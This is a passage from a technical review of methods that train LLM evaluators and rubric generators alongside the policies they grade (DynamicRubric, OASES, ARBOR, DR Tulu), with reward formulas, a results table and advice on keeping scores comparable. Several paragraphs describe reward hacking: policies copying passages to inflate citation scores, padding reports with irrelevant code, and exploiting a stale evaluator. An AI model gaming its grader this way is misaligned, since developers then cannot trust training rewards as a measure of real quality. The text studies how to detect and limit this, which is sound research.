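*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent, has a more direct test. A generator model reads a group of answers and writes criteria to distinguish them, and a frozen verifier applies the criteria. After one round of policy training, the researchers continued with either the same generator or one updated on the new policy's answers. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four writing benchmarks. Extra training probably doesn't explain this, because a generator that trained for longer on the old policy's answers could get worse.

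If the verifier accepts a share *v* of the answers under a criterion, the generator's reward for that criterion is *v*(1 − *v*). A criterion that four of eight answers meet earns 0.25, and one that all eight meet earns 0. But reversing every verdict leaves this reward unchanged, so a criterion that favors the worse answers earns as much as its opposite. The researchers therefore also reward the generator for criteria that correctly rank a separate set of answers whose order is known.

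Removing these ranked answers reduced the generator's average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the reward for separating answers reduced it to 52.7%. The generator could probably already tell good answers from bad ones fairly well. The experiment doesn't show whether that would last through many rounds without the ranked answers. Tencent now uses a model trained this way for all AI answers in WeChat Search, where it increased searches and time spent, though neither measures accuracy.

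### Training search and evaluation together

The evaluator can also change continuously. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, one model learns to search and to evaluate its own progress. After each search, it answers the question using only what it has found so far, and a rule scores that answer against the reference. The reward for search *t* is

0.5 × (score after search *t* − score after search *t* − 1)

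In the invented question about where the architect of the Harrow Street Library was born, the first search identifies Edith Marlow but not the city, so the answer still scores 0. The second search finds Leeds and raises the score to 1, which earns a reward of 0.5. A third search that misled the model into a wrong answer would earn −0.5. The training method, PPO, passes some of the credit for the second search back to the first. The final answer earns its usual score, and the intermediate answers are also training examples, each rewarded with its own score.

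The table compares this with other evaluators. It gives F1 on three datasets.

| Evaluator | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the policy (OASES) | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Current policy, without training in evaluation | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 |
| Frozen Qwen 7B | 57.7 | 57.9 | 27.9 |
| Frozen Qwen 32B | 57.1 | 58.5 | 28.1 |
| Frozen GPT-4o | 57.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |
| Trained with the policy, but no reward for searches | 58.8 | 58.6 | 27.6 |
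| None, final answer only | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |

Frozen evaluators did slightly worse on average than no evaluator, and a much larger one hardly helped. Training the model to evaluate without rewarding its searches didn't help either. Only doing both helped, by about 2 points on average over the final-answer reward. The advantage may be smaller, because Zhang and colleagues report the OASES agent's F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA as 58.1 in their main results, which would put it behind GPT-4o on that dataset.

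OASES is only partly self-graded. The policy and the evaluator share weights, but every score comes from a reference answer, so the model can't earn a reward just by agreeing with itself. OASES therefore needs a reference answer for every training question.

### Criteria that change during training

An evaluator with frozen weights can also adapt if the criteria it applies change. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a store of criteria for good searching. An outside model, Qwen3-Plus, compares rollouts that had high and low F1 scores on the same question and drafts criteria that might explain the difference. ARBOR keeps a draft only if it separates the rollouts and its scores correlate with F1. Qwen3-Plus periodically merges the remaining drafts into general criteria, such as naming both the entity and the missing fact in a query. ARBOR removes a criterion when it stops separating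 rollouts or its scores no longer correlate with F1.

At each step, Qwen3-Plus compares pairs of rollouts under two of the criteria ARBOR has learned. The result adds a small bonus or penalty to the F1 reward, which gives GRPO something to learn from even when all the answers in a group are wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 40.7% to 23.4%. But a group of wrong answers gives no evidence about which rollout searched better, so ARBOR relies on the assumption that criteria learned on other questions still apply.

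ARBOR raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points for policies with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-Plus also graded these answers, but grading with a second model showed the same trend, and exact match rose by 1.5 to 2.0 points. ARBOR beat fixed checklists written for each question by 2.7, 4.2 and 6.1 points.

Those fixed checklists also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating. Liu and colleagues came closer in another experiment, which varied how many drafts ARBOR collects before merging them. Performance was best with 8 and dropped with 32, which they attribute to the criteria falling behind the policy.

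The first version of DR Tulu adapts its criteria to individual questions. Before training, a model searches the web and writes a starting rubric for most questions, and these rubrics stay in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest attempts, including what they retrieved, and adds criteria. Some reward useful new information, and others penalize faults such as copying passages to improve the citation score. GPT-4.1-mini applies the criteria. To limit the cost, DR Tulu keeps only the added criteria whose scores vary most between attempts.

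In a small test with a single question, the policy began putting irrelevant Python code in its reports. The rubric writer detected this and added a penalty, and the code became less common. A rubric written before training probably would not have included that penalty. In full training, removing the added criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued.

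Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had trained DR Tulu. After 1,000 steps, the policy had gained 4.4 points instead of 5.7. A weak evaluator can apparently still be useful, even though Qwen3-8B added criteria based only on the policy's final answers, not on what the policy had retrieved. But the runs with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks, so a changing rubric still needs an outside check.

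### Keeping scores comparable

GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so replacing the evaluator does little direct harm to an update if a single evaluator grades all of those attempts. But after the replacement, the reward curve mixes changes in the answers with changes in the grading. The developer can separate the two by having the old evaluator grade the new answers too.

Suppose the old evaluator gives the old answers an average score of 0.60 and the new answers 0.66, while the new evaluator gives the new answers 0.58. The reward curve falls by 0.02 because the new evaluator scores the new answers 0.08 lower than the old one does, which outweighs their gain of 0.06 under the old evaluator. Only external labels can show whether that gain came from better answers or from exploiting the old evaluator.

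A frozen evaluator avoids this bookkeeping and makes a run easier to audit, so it is the simpler choice for a short run in which scores on the hidden check keep improving. Updating the evaluator becomes more attractive when the policy's answers no longer resemble those in the original tests. The evaluator should then pass the same tests again, this time on the current policy's answers.

The larger risk is that the policy and the evaluator learn the same mistake. If a misleading page leads both to give York as the architect's birthplace, they will agree more often while accuracy falls. OASES and ARBOR limit this risk with reference answers. A few labels may be enough, since Agentic Self-Learning got past its plateau with true answers from 1% of a public dataset.

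A fixed set of labeled answers lets the developer compare evaluators across the whole run, but it can go out of date because its answers come from earlier policies and won't include new ways of fooling the evaluator. The developer also needs to label a fresh sample from the current policy now and then. If each sample had 100 wrong answers, a rise in the false-positive rate from 16% to 30% would be unlikely to be chance and would be a good reason to pause the run.
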